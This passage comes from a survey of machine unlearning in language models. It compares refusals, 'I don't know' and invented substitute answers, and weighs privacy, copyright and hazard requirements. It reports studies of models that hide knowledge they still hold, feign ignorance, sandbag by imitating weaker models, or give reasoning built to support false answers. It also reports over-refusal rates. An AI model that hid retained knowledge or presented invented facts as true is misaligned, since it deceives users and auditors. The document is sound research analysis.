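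The reply is fair, but stability is necessary for honesty only if the first statement was correct. If a model wrongly says "I don't know" and then gives the right answer when asked again, the second answer is the honest one, and the metric penalises the correction. Low multiple-choice accuracy isn't proof of unlearning either, since a method can lower the probability of the answer letters without changing what the model knows about the answers. To find out whether the knowledge is gone, researchers have to examine something other than the model's answers.

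### "Pretending to forget"

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to look inside a model. The researchers trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to withhold a fact on request, without removing it, so that a company's assistant could, for example, tell an employee something and keep it from an outside consultant. The user's prompt contains a marked word, such as "Paris", followed by a question. The model should reply "forgot" if the marked word is the answer, and otherwise answer normally. At best, the models said "forgot" in about 95% of the cases where they should have, and answered about 80% of the other questions correctly.

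To see where the model switches, Takashiro and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the步 final step that turns a model's last layer into next-token scores and applies it to earlier layers. This gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there. For a question about where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" appeared at an earlier point in the prompt whether or not it was the marked word. "Forgot" took over only in the last layer, at the last token before the reply. Takashiro and colleagues summed this up by writing that language models "pretend to forget".

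The phrase suits that experiment, since the models needed to keep the fact for authorised users and "forgot" was false by design. The measurements behind it are less clear. The paper also calculates an internal answer score, which rises with the number of layers at which the answer is the top token. Models with the usual kinds of tuning scored only 0.02 to 0.06 on questions about real authors like those in the training data, and 0.14 to 0.42 on questions about world facts. Models with only the last layer tuned scored 0.00 to 0.05, which the paper interprets as more aggressive forgetting. That interpretation can't be right, because training the last layer doesn't change what the earlier layers compute. A low score may just mean that the logit lens fails to detect the answer.

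*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* later found a similar pattern in models meant to forget permanently. It compared each layer's activations on the same questions before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply after that. This suggests that the training mostly changed how the model turns its internal state into words. It doesn't prove that the early layers contain the forgotten answer, since similar activations may reflect only the question's wording and general topic.

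### Whether models register their own ignorance

If a model had an internal signal that it had lost a fact, a developer might only need to connect that signal to the words "I don't know". Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features. Some of these features are active mostly for names the model knows, such as Harry Potter, and others mostly for invented names, such as Jaime Vasquez.

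They then used gradient ascent to make a Llama 3.1 model unlearn 20 famous people, continuing until it stopped giving the right answers or training ended. The "known" features became somewhat less active, but the "unknown" ones didn't become more active, so the model still didn't represent the names as unfamiliar internally. The share of tokens related to each person that they could read from the activations also hardly changed.

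Their own method trains the model to suppress the "known" features and activate the "unknown" ones when a forgotten name appears. Both sets of features moved as intended, unsurprisingly, since the training targeted them. The drop in readable tokens is better evidence because the loss didn't include those tokens. But the Llama model still answered 46.8% of the forget questions correctly, down from 81.1%. If it had said "I don't know" to all of them, many of those statements would have been false.

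A model also may not say that something is unfamiliar, even when its internal signals show that it is. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) followed a model of Classical Chinese through training. The ratio of the model's perplexity, a measure of surprise, on false historical events to its perplexity on real ones grew from 1.21 to 1.50. Its use of words that express uncertainty stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend. These numbers are very rough because the tracking set had only three items, but they are consistent with RMU's rejection rate of 1.36%. A model apparently has to learn separately to put its uncertainty into words.

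Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to detect what a model knows without relying on its replies. For each question, they took the model's activation and subtracted its activation for the same question with the identifying name removed. The remainder should represent what the name contributes. They expected these remainders to point in similar directions for a subject the model knows and to scatter for one it doesn't. The remainders for questions about Harry Potter and about TOFU's invented authors differed in this way on all ten models tested.

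Part of that gap could arise because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, whereas 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, and varied subjects would scatter more anyway. After unlearning, attacks that put examples in the prompt tended to recover less of the knowledge when there was more scatter (a correlation of about −0.5), but Peleg and colleagues found that the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack. They also point out that nobody has a sure way to tell what a model knows, since that would require training one from scratch on data that provably excludes the subject.

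### Two readings of the same internals

Two papers from September 2026 disagree about whether unlearned models still hold the answers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to it. The method gives the model a question with several possible answers and records the model's activation at the end of each answer. It uses questions the model is known to answer correctly to find the direction in which activations for right answers differ from those for wrong ones. It then picks the answer whose activation lies furthest in that direction.

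This readout often found the right answer even when a model gave a wrong one. When eight models were told to answer against what they knew, it was correct 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions they didn't know. For most models trained to hide an ability, it was correct 85% to 93% of the time, but only 63% for one trained to imitate a weaker model. After RMU, the readout's accuracy on a Gemma model fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known, so by this test "I don't know" would be a true answer from that model.

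Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different tool. They trained a small decoder on part of the forget set to write out answers from the activations at a given layer, then tested it on the rest. One question was what year a television presenter had hosted a celebrity's stag party. The model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from the activations three layers before the last. RMU had appeared to remove the knowledge in earlier multiple-choice probes, but here the decoder recovered many of the supposedly forgotten answers.

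They also prove that this can happen in principle. In the last step, a model multiplies its internal state by a matrix to get a score $z_i$ for every token $i$. Suppose the forgotten fact shifts the state in a direction that adds the same amount $\lambda$ to every score. The probabilities don't change, because

$$\frac{e^{z_i+\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+\lambda}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The internal state then contains the fact, but no output reveals it. The proof doesn't show that any particular method has this effect, which is why the decoder experiment matters.

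The two results can both be right, because the tests differ in how much help they give in recovering the knowledge. Dingeto checks whether the model singles out the correct option on its own, and counts knowledge as removed if no prompt or password brings it back. He accepts that light retraining could still restore some of it. Reisizadeh and colleagues train the decoder on other forgotten answers, so it learns to read traces that the model no longer uses. "I don't know" can therefore be a fair description of what the RMU model can say even if the information is still in its parameters.

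The right standard depends on what the statement is for. Someone chatting with the model needs to know whether it can answer, while Marta Ellingham needs to know whether anyone, including a person with a copy of the parameters, could get her address out of it. Neither internal test is enough on its own. Dingeto reports that a model can be trained to defeat his readout, and that the readout can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. His cleanest result on erasure also comes from a single RMU run.

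### Whether a trained "I don't know" can be a lie

*Unlearners Can Lie* makes a strong claim in its title, because lying usually means saying something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. A false "I don't know" is a lie in this sense only if the model has something like a belief about its own knowledge and something like an aim to mislead.

There are good reasons to doubt both. Refusal training rewards the sentence itself, since the loss is $-\log P(\text{"I don't know"} \mid x)$. The model can minimise this loss without representing its own knowledge at all, so it may say "I don't know" when it does know. The experiment with the sentence about California supports this, because a model that prefers "I don't know" and a remark about the weather equally often isn't reporting a belief when it says "I don't know".

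The opposing case relies on internal evidence. Dingeto found that the direction his readout uses also affects what the model does. When he added it to the activations of a wrong option, the model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So a model that denies knowing an answer can contain a state that marks the answer as correct and normally helps to produce it. Beliefs do at least part of their work in this way. A prompt can also give the model an aim to deceive, such as by telling it to "feign complete ignorance" of ten famous people.

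This evidence is only indirect for unlearned models. Dingeto studied models told or trained to give wrong answers, not models trained to say "I don't know" about a forget set. Takashiro and colleagues showed a late switch from the answer to "forgot", but a learned reflex could also produce that. It is therefore fair to call such a reply false, but calling it a lie would go beyond what anyone has shown. Gu and colleagues' definition of a dishonest reply mentions neither belief nor intention.

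If a developer knows that a model still holds an address and trains it to say that it doesn't, the developer is deceiving users and anyone who audits the model, whatever one thinks of the model's own mind. "I don't know" is evidence of removal only if the model would have replied differently had it still known the address. A model trained directly to give that reply would give it even if it still knew the address, so the reply is not evidence that the address was removed.

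## Giving a plausible substitute

"I don't know" becomes true once the knowledge is gone. An invented address is false whether or not the model still holds the real one. A substitute is a fluent reply that differs from the forgotten answer and that the model gives as if it were an ordinary answer. There are three kinds:

- A generic continuation carries on the user's text as any competent writer might, for example with a new scene in place of the novel's next page.
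- An invented fact answers a factual question with something false, such as "8 Mill Road, Ashby" for Marta Ellingham's address.
- A true updated answer replaces outdated information with what is now correct, such as the current treatment in place of the abandoned one.

Only the invented fact misinforms the user, but a method designed to produce generic continuations can produce invented facts as well.

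### Building a target for every token

The approach goes back to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which tried to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. The paper raises two objections to gradient ascent. If a passage reads "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is". And if the text says that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely next word.

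Instead, they asked what a model that had never read the books would have predicted at each token. They call this the generic prediction, and they approximate it in four steps:

1. They train a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced model" brings up Harry Potter on the slightest hint, completing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Tokens that score higher in this copy than in the original are probably tied to the books.
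2. They replace distinctive names. GPT-4 read passages from the books and proposed ordinary equivalents for about 1,500 terms, so that "Harry" became "Jon" and "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy". The original model then predicts the next token throughout the translated text.
3. They combine the two sets of scores to get one target token for each position.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the untranslated books, with these target tokens in place of the real next words.

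The third step uses this formula:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\max\big(0,\ v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\big)$$

Each $v$ lists one score per token in the vocabulary. The original model produces $v_{\text{translated}}$ from the translated text, and the reinforced model produces $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ from the real text. The weight $\alpha$, which Eldan and Russinovich set to 5, controls how heavily the formula penalises a token linked to the books. The target is the token with the highest final score.

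The made-up scores below show the calculation for the word after "Harry Potter studies".

| Next token | Translated text | Reinforced model | Rise | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | −12.0 |
| art | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| law | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 |

"Magic" starts with the highest score but loses 15 points, so the target becomes "art". Without the maximum in the formula, a token would gain points whenever its score fell in the reinforced model, and "law" would rise to 5.0 and overtake "art" at 4.8.

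In the real experiment, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to 0.08 after 80 training steps and to zero after 120. Most of the lost probability went to "the", which rose from 0.09 to 0.57, while "law" reached only 0.03. The model had learned a generic way to continue the sentence rather than a new subject for Harry to study.

The name replacements cause a problem when a name occurs twice. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model would learn to replace the second "Harry" with "Jon" even though the sentence begins with "Harry". Eldan and Russinovich therefore leave later occurrences of a replaced term out of the loss and lower the scores of replacements for terms that have already appeared.

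Both sources of scores were useful. The reinforced model alone didn't work even on simple prompts about Harry's best friends, because the original model already scored the answer so high that further training hardly changed its scores. Name replacement alone could remove as much knowledge as the full method, but it hurt performance on general benchmarks more.

### A new story and a false biography

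Fine-tuning took about one hour of GPU time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the model's original training. On 300 prompts designed to bring out knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General abilities declined only slightly. The score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 0.577 to 0.557.

Whether a plausible substitute is acceptable depends on the prompt. Given a sentence in which Harry returns to class and sees his best friends, the model continued with "Sarah and Emily", a reasonable start to a different story. But when asked "Who is Harry Potter?", it replied that he is "a British actor, writer, and director", a false biography. It also described Snape as a character from the television show *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. The training targets were only meant to be plausible next words, and the method doesn't check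 whether the sentences they form make claims about the real world.

Eldan and Russinovich found some leaks themselves. In a list of famous fictional schools, the model included Hogwarts but assigned it to a "Harry Hex" series. They described the leaks as knowledge someone could get from Wikipedia without reading the books, and they released the model so that others could look for more.

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tried ten plain prompts. Two replies named Harry Potter, and two others came close. He also asked what a muggle is and told the model not to make anything up. It once explained the word correctly but credited the Harry Potter books to Terry Pratchett, and another time it referred him to "the harry harris series by jasper fforde". Pratchett and Fforde are real novelists, but they wrote no such books. When asked about "he who shall not be named", the model described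 a video game villain called Voldemar Grunther.

Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show a danger of partial forgetting. The model leaked part of the forgotten material and invented the rest in the same reply, so a reader couldn't tell which was which.

Changing the language also brought the knowledge back. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), researchers asked in Russian who Dumbledore was, and the model correctly identified him as a character from J.K. Rowling's novels. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier test that could still identify parts of the books as training text after unlearning. It suggests that resisting a determined attacker may be too strict a standard for removing a large body of text, and that it might be better to judge the model on average prompts.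 That is a fair defence against the recognition test, but not against Shostack's questions, which a curious reader might ask.

### Alternative answers in AltPO

Alternate preference optimization (AltPO) replaces whole answers instead of single tokens. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* to address faults they saw in two existing methods. NPO makes the old answer less likely but doesn't train the model on a good reply. A method they call IdkPO pairs each old answer with a fixed reply such as "I don't know". That reply has little to do with the question and differs greatly from the model's usual answers, so they argue that teaching it requires larger parameter changes, which can damage the model's other answers.

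A wrong answer to the same question needs a smaller change. To go from "her father is a civil engineer" to "her father is a dentist", the model only has to change the profession, and both sentences are already in its usual style. This is why Mekala and colleagues expect alternatives written for each question to give a more stable training signal.

The model writes the alternative answers itself, given a question, the original answer, and an instruction to write another version with "alternate plausible facts". Mekala and colleagues collect five replies per question at temperature 1, so the model samples each token according to its ordinary probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. One invented author in TOFU has a father who is a civil engineer and a mother who is unemployed. The samples changed her parents' occupations to florist and chef, dentist and financial advisor,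 and audiologist and veterinarian. Two of the five samples were identical.

Training then compares each alternative $y_a$ with the old answer $y_f$. Two quantities measure how far each has moved since the start:

$$\Delta_a = \log\frac{P(y_a\mid x;\theta)}{P(y_a\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \Delta_f = \log\frac{P(y_f\mid x;\theta)}{P(y_f\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})}$$

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_a-\Delta_f)\big)\right] - w_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_r\mid x_r;\theta)\big]$$

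The first term shrinks as the gap in log-probability between the alternative and the old answer grows. The second is ordinary training on retained questions $x_r$ and answers $y_r$, with weight $w_r$. At the start, both $\Delta$ values are zero, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the first term is about 13.9. If the log-probability of the alternative rises by 5 and that of the old answer falls by 15, the term drops to about 2.5. Because the first term depends only on the gap, it can also shrink while both answers become less likely, if the old answer's log-probability falls faster.

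The table shows results for removing a tenth of TOFU from a Llama 2 model. "Forget quality" is TOFU's p-value for the truth ratio. "Text match" is a similar p-value for how much the replies look like gibberish. "Plausible" is the share of replies to forget questions that GPT-4o mini judged coherent and consistent with the question.

| Model | Forget quality | Text match | Plausible | Performance elsewhere |
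|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on retained authors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.68 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| IdkPO | 0.37 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

IdkPO scored low for plausibility even though the judge's instructions accept coherent refusals such as "I don't know". The model often failed to produce the reply it was trained on. When asked about one father's profession, it wrote "hh alloof. hopefully." On the smallest forget set, 1% of the authors, IdkPO scored 1.00 for plausibility and AltPO scored 0.83, so fixed replies seem to cause trouble mainly when the forget set is larger.

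AltPO's advantage also varies with the model. On a smaller Llama 3.2 model, its forget quality was still 0.51, but the text match was only 0.00003, so its replies were easy to distinguish from those of the model trained only on retained authors. A plausible reply also gets full marks even if it is false, such as one that gives an author's father the wrong profession. Li and colleagues, whose judge rates the fluency of unlearned replies, likewise ask for natural replies "irrespective of their semantic content".

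### Learning the new answer doesn't erase the old one

Mekala and colleagues also trained a version of AltPO that made the alternative answers more likely without making the old answer less likely. Its replies were more plausible, scoring 0.95, but its forget quality was only about 10⁻¹², compared with 0.74 for full AltPO. A version with an ordinary training loss, which they consider close to Eldan and Russinovich's method, did no better. A model can therefore learn to say "dentist" and still score "civil engineer" far above wrong answers other than "dentist". As with a trained "I don't know", the substitute hides knowledge that the model still has.

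The model is less confident in its invented answers when there are more alternatives per question. Mekala and colleagues found that the probability it gave to its own replies to forget questions fell from 0.99 before unlearning to 0.87 with one alternative per question, 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. They suggest that a system could use this drop to filter out uncertain replies and prevent misinformation. But the model trained only on retained authors gave its replies a probability of 0.89 on questions it could only guess at. A filter would therefore need a high threshold to catch ordinary guesses, and would then risk blocking correct answers too.

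If a filter did catch the false replies, the user would get a refusal or an admission of ignorance instead, and the invented answers would serve only to keep training stable. Mekala and colleagues allow for this. They say their study doesn't settle how an unlearned model should ideally behave, and propose that after unlearning, practitioners adapt the model to the behaviour they want.

### Counterfactual answers and their costs

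Later work often calls invented answers "counterfactual". *CiPO* (2026) uses them for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It prompts a model for a plausible but incorrect answer that changes every relevant fact, with the instruction "Do not mention this is a counterfactual answer." It also uses a second prompt to generate a short line of reasoning that leads confidently to a given answer. A user who reads the reasoning to check such a reply would find apparent support for it.

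*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism. They tested seven methods on the famous people in RWKU and calculated each method's retain cost, which is the accuracy lost on facts to keep divided by the accuracy lost on facts to forget. A value of 0.5 means that the model loses one point of accuracy on the facts to keep for every two points it loses on the facts to forget.

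| Method | Trained reply | Cost, Llama 3 | Cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | None | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | Refusal | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO with refusals | Refusal | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | Invented answer | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DPO with invented facts | Invented facts | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning on invented facts | Invented facts | 1.30 | 1.60 |

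The three methods that train on invented facts all did more damage to knowledge the model should keep than the other four methods did. With plain fine-tuning on invented facts, both models lost more of what they should have kept than of what they should have forgotten. AltPO did the least damage of the three, but Llama 3's accuracy on facts to keep still fell from 92% to 53%. On TOFU, by contrast, AltPO preserved performance. Mekala and colleagues had blamed similar damage in RWKU's own DPO test on a lack of training on retained answers, so some of the difference may depend on how each experiment protects other knowledge.

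Ye and colleagues attribute much of the harm to contradictions among the invented facts. Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one training passage and in Tokyo in another. Other contradictions are harder to spot, such as when separate changes to a person's father and grandfather make the family tree impossible.

They measured the effect by comparing gradients, which show how training on each passage would change the parameters. If two gradients point in opposing directions, training on one passage partly undoes training on the other. This happened for fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages but nearly half of pairs of invented ones. To make the inventions consistent, Ye and colleagues built a procedure that first extracts a person's birth date, birthplace, education and family relationships. It removed the conflicts and reduced the damage, but took more computation. The invented details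 are still false, and a consistent false biography is probably more convincing than a contradictory one.

The second problem they found is "hallucination spillover". Models trained on invented answers also made up more information about unrelated topics. They compare this to over-refusal, but the person asking can see a refusal, whereas someone who gets an invented answer on an unrelated topic has no sign that unlearning caused it.

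A plausible substitute defeats the purpose when the aim is to remove a falsehood. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on software packages that models make up, describes earlier work in which aggressive unlearning damaged the model, while cautious unlearning left it to make up new falsehoods. The model was therefore trained to give a safe fallback such as "I'm not sure".

Model editing can avoid the falsehood by installing a true, updated answer. Li and colleagues give the example of changing the answer to who is president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The side effects depend a lot on the method. When they used five editing methods to replace 40 facts with refusals, a method called ROME cut a Llama 2 model's word overlap with the right answers to 0.01 on the forget set and 0.04 on the retain set, which means it broke the model. A newer method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.08 and 0.69. Although these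 edits installed refusals rather than new facts, a correct new answer would also be of little use if installing it ruined the rest of the model.

### For and against an invented fact

Supporters of substitutes can argue that they keep the conversation fluent and resemble what an uninformed model might say. A refusal can also draw attention to the removed item, which a substitute avoids. If the model gives an address for everybody, an address for Marta Ellingham attracts no attention. Mekala and colleagues give privacy as a reason for preferring substitutes to nonsense.

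This protection works best for obscure facts. Anyone who has heard of Harry Potter will notice that something is wrong when a model calls him an actor. Asking the same question repeatedly can also expose the substitute, because a model trained on five alternative addresses may give a different one each time. A careful user would notice this, but less careful users could go to different wrong addresses.

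The main objection is that the user receives false information and can't tell. Someone who needs the answer will look elsewhere after a refusal or a line of nonsense, but has no reason to after a confident substitute. Gu and colleagues class such substitutes as dishonest for this reason.

Training a model on invented facts rewards it for giving answers that the developer knows are false. One defense is that a model retrained without the data would sometimes guess too, so the substitute adds no new kind of error, but developers try to reduce such guessing. A general warning that the model can make mistakes doesn't tell users which answers the developer made false on purpose.

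### The four cases

A substitute works best when the user asks the model to continue a passage from a novel. A newly written scene continues the story without claiming that anything is true, though it must differ enough from the author's text. If the user instead asks what happens on the next page of the actual book, an invented plot is a false answer, and the model should make clear that the scene is its own.

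For the home address, a developer could check that no substitute address exists, which would protect the people at 8 Mill Road. But an old friend's birthday card would still get lost, and anyone who looked for the house would discover the address was false. A refusal protects Marta Ellingham without these problems.

When a model has unlearned the superseded medical guidance, an invented dose or treatment could injure a patient who has no reason to doubt it. Only the third kind of substitute is acceptable, and somebody has to check that the new advice is correct and replace it when medical opinion changes again.

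For the hazardous biology question, a false procedure might waste an attacker's time, but it might also harm a student who asks a similar question for legitimate reasons and follows the answer in a laboratory. Substitution is also technically difficult here. Gu and colleagues note that the methods usually depend on particular names, so they don't extend naturally to a broad field such as the one WMDP covers. Eldan and Russinovich expected the same difficulty with textbooks, which have fewer distinctive terms to replace than a series of fantasy novels.

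### False statements about real people

Invented facts about a living person also raise a legal question in the European Union, where Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever controls the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The Vienna privacy campaign group noyb has based two complaints against OpenAI on this accuracy requirement.

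The first, from April 2024, was about a birth date. According to TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*, ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date for noyb's founder, Max Schrems, and OpenAI said it could not correct or erase the date. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* adds that OpenAI offered only to block the information on certain prompts. Noyb asked Austria's data-protection authority to investigate and impose a fine.

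The second complaint, which noyb (2025) addressed to Norway's authority on 20 March 2025, involves a much more serious fabrication. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the reply correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. Noyb wants the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

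TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that ChatGPT has since gained web search and no longer calls Holmen a murderer. Noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as lead authority, and its last update in the log on noyb's case page is from 30 June 2025. The page still lists the complaint as pending after more than 18 months.

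It isn't settled whether every invented statement about a person counts as personal data. Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), argue that the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. On that test, a new scene in a novel would normally not count as personal data, but a substitute address would, because the training makes it look like an ordinary fact.

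Both complaints concern errors that nobody intended. A developer who trained a model to say that Marta Ellingham lives at 8 Mill Road would have a weaker defence, because the developer chose to replace her real address with a false one. In the Schrems case, Noyb objected that ChatGPT kept giving wrong dates "instead of telling users that it doesn't have the necessary data".

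## What privacy, copyright, hazardous knowledge and correction each require

The right reply depends on why the developer removed the information. Noyb's objection suggests that "I don't have that information" would have been an acceptable reply about Max Schrems's birth date. The same reply would not help a patient who needs to know the current treatment. A novelist may accept any reply that doesn't reproduce her text.

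The reason for removal also determines whether changing the reply is enough. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that are both called unlearning. Removal typically means taking data out of the training set and training a new model without it. Suppression means making unwanted outputs less likely by changing the model or filtering its outputs. Neither goal guarantees the other. A model can still store an address that it no longer gives, and a model retrained without a particular phone number can still produce it because it was trained on many similar numbers.

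In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by the same two goals, removal and suppression. They count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and training on refusals or wrong answers as suppression. In this classification, no method both aims at removal and specifies a reply. A developer who needs the information gone and a sensible reply in its place therefore has two tasks, and has to test each separately.

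### Five questions that narrow the choice

Five questions about a removal request rule out most of the possible replies:

- **From whom must the model keep the information?** A refusal can be enough if the developer only has to keep it from ordinary users. If people with a copy of the parameters mustn't get it either, it has to be gone.
- **What harm follows if someone believes a wrong reply?** The more serious the harm, the stronger the case against invented facts.
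- **May the removal be visible?** If not, the model can't give a notice or an unusual refusal for the removed item alone.
- **What else about the subject must the model still answer?** This sets the scope, and so how much over-refusal the developer can accept.
- **Is there a true replacement?** If there is, and nothing forbids giving it, any other reply withholds something the user could have had.

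Over-refusal near the edge of the scope varies a lot by topic. *Unlearning That Lasts* tested whether JensUn, which trains a model to reply "No idea", also makes it decline questions on neighbouring topics. The test used 400 such questions, each worded ten ways. Of the 4,000 replies, 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% were repeated fragments of a refusal. The combined rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for those close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The 400 questions came from the retain training set, so the rate could be higher for questions the model wasn't trained on. A 9% rate may be tolerable for fishing history but would be alarming for questions about treating infections.

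### Private data

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased, for instance when the data is no longer necessary or they withdraw their consent. There are exceptions, including some for the public interest and research. Researchers often assume that the article covers trained models as well as training data, but Cooper and colleagues stress that this is still debated.

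The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* on 17 December 2024 at the request of Ireland's authority. The opinion explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Two risks must both be insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

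A trained refusal or "I don't know" reduces only the risk from queries, and only in the formats where the model gives that reply. The test also concerns everyone whose data went into the model, so unlearning Marta Ellingham's address wouldn't make the model anonymous. It's unclear how far "reasonably likely" extends. Asking for the address in another language surely counts, but training a decoder on the model's internal activations, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did, may not.

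Removing personal data from a model has a legal advantage over training the model to give a particular reply. Suppose a developer unlawfully used personal data to train a model, then made the model anonymous. The EDPB considers that if running the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR would not apply to running it, and the original breach should not affect its later use. If the data stays in the model, the authorities have to assess how far the breach affects that use. If another company deploys the model, they should also consider whether it properly checked that the developer had not broken the law.

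European law also offers a precedent for suppression. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google could limit a delisting to the versions of its search engine for EU member states. Google also had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, users in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name. Cooper and colleagues see this as close to output suppression, since Google did not have to delete the underlying data. Under a similar rule, a chatbot could comply by reliably refusing to give out an address, even if the model still held it.

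The right standard depends on the complaint. If Marta Ellingham objects that the developer used her data without consent, suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy, as Cooper and colleagues argue. It might also not matter whether the model can still infer facts about her from data that other people properly agreed to share. If she objects that strangers can find her house, the model's outputs matter most.

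Protecting privacy also means limiting what a model infers about a person, not only which facts it has stored. Someone could give the model a few public details about Marta Ellingham and ask what illness she is likely to have. Even if her medical records were never in the training data, the model could guess correctly from what it has learned about similar people. Cooper and colleagues note that an incorrect guess about a person's health may also violate her privacy. A reply such as "I don't guess at private people's medical conditions" avoids both correct and incorrect guesses.

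For her address, the five questions lead to a category refusal. They rule out an invented address, any other real address and a notice about her. If she chairs the local council, the model must still answer questions about her work there. "I don't know" is acceptable if it is true and the model also says it about other private people's addresses.

### Copyrighted text

US copyright protects original expression, such as the wording of a paragraph, but not the facts or ideas in it. An output can infringe if its expression is "substantially similar" to the protected work, although the law allows some copying, as in parody and criticism. Cooper and colleagues report in the October 2025 revision of their paper that courts had so far rejected the claim that all outputs of generative models are derivative works (adaptations that need the rights holder's permission). In the most comparable earlier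 cases, courts had ruled that making intermediate copies to produce something new was fair use. Cooper and colleagues think courts are less likely to excuse an output that closely resembles the original. They leave aside whether the model's parameters raise a copyright problem.

Unlearning the novel passage should therefore only stop the model from reproducing the next page. The model can still name the characters, summarise the plot and discuss whether the book is any good. Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning went much further than removing the text, and their model described Harry Potter as a British actor. Copyright law doesn't require a model to forget who Harry Potter is, so that reply did harm without protecting any right the law gives the rights holder.

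The narrow scope is hard to enforce because Cooper and colleagues know of no computable measure of substantial similarity. Courts use subjective tests, and a feature such as a colour scheme may matter in one work and not in another. A developer can stop the model from repeating long runs of words from the novel, but the model could still closely imitate a scene in different words. A filter also needs some record of the protected text to recognise it, so the system as a whole still holds information about the book.

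These limits weaken the case for a newly written continuation. Authors also control adaptations of their work, so a new chapter with the same characters and events might infringe copyright even if it repeats no sentences from the book. A chapter that departs further from the book carries less risk but is less like what the user asked for. The safer reply is "I can't continue this novel because it is under copyright, but I can summarise what happens next." This exposes nobody, gives the user true information, and is accurate whether or not the text is still in the parameters.

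Cooper and colleagues call it "tempting but incorrect" to argue that any output is lawful if a model that never saw the novel would have written it too. Independent creation is a defence to infringement, but the developer would have to be sure that no copy or adaptation of the novel remained in the training data. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, because the data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. If a model retrained without the novel doesn't produce the same output, this doesn't prove that the novel caused it, because two models trained on identical data can also give different outputs.

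### Hazardous knowledge

The purpose of removing hazardous knowledge is to prevent people from using it, and usually nobody has a personal claim to it. A US executive order, since rescinded, described the concern as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers often test for such knowledge with the WMDP benchmark and treat a lower score after unlearning as a sign that the model is safer.

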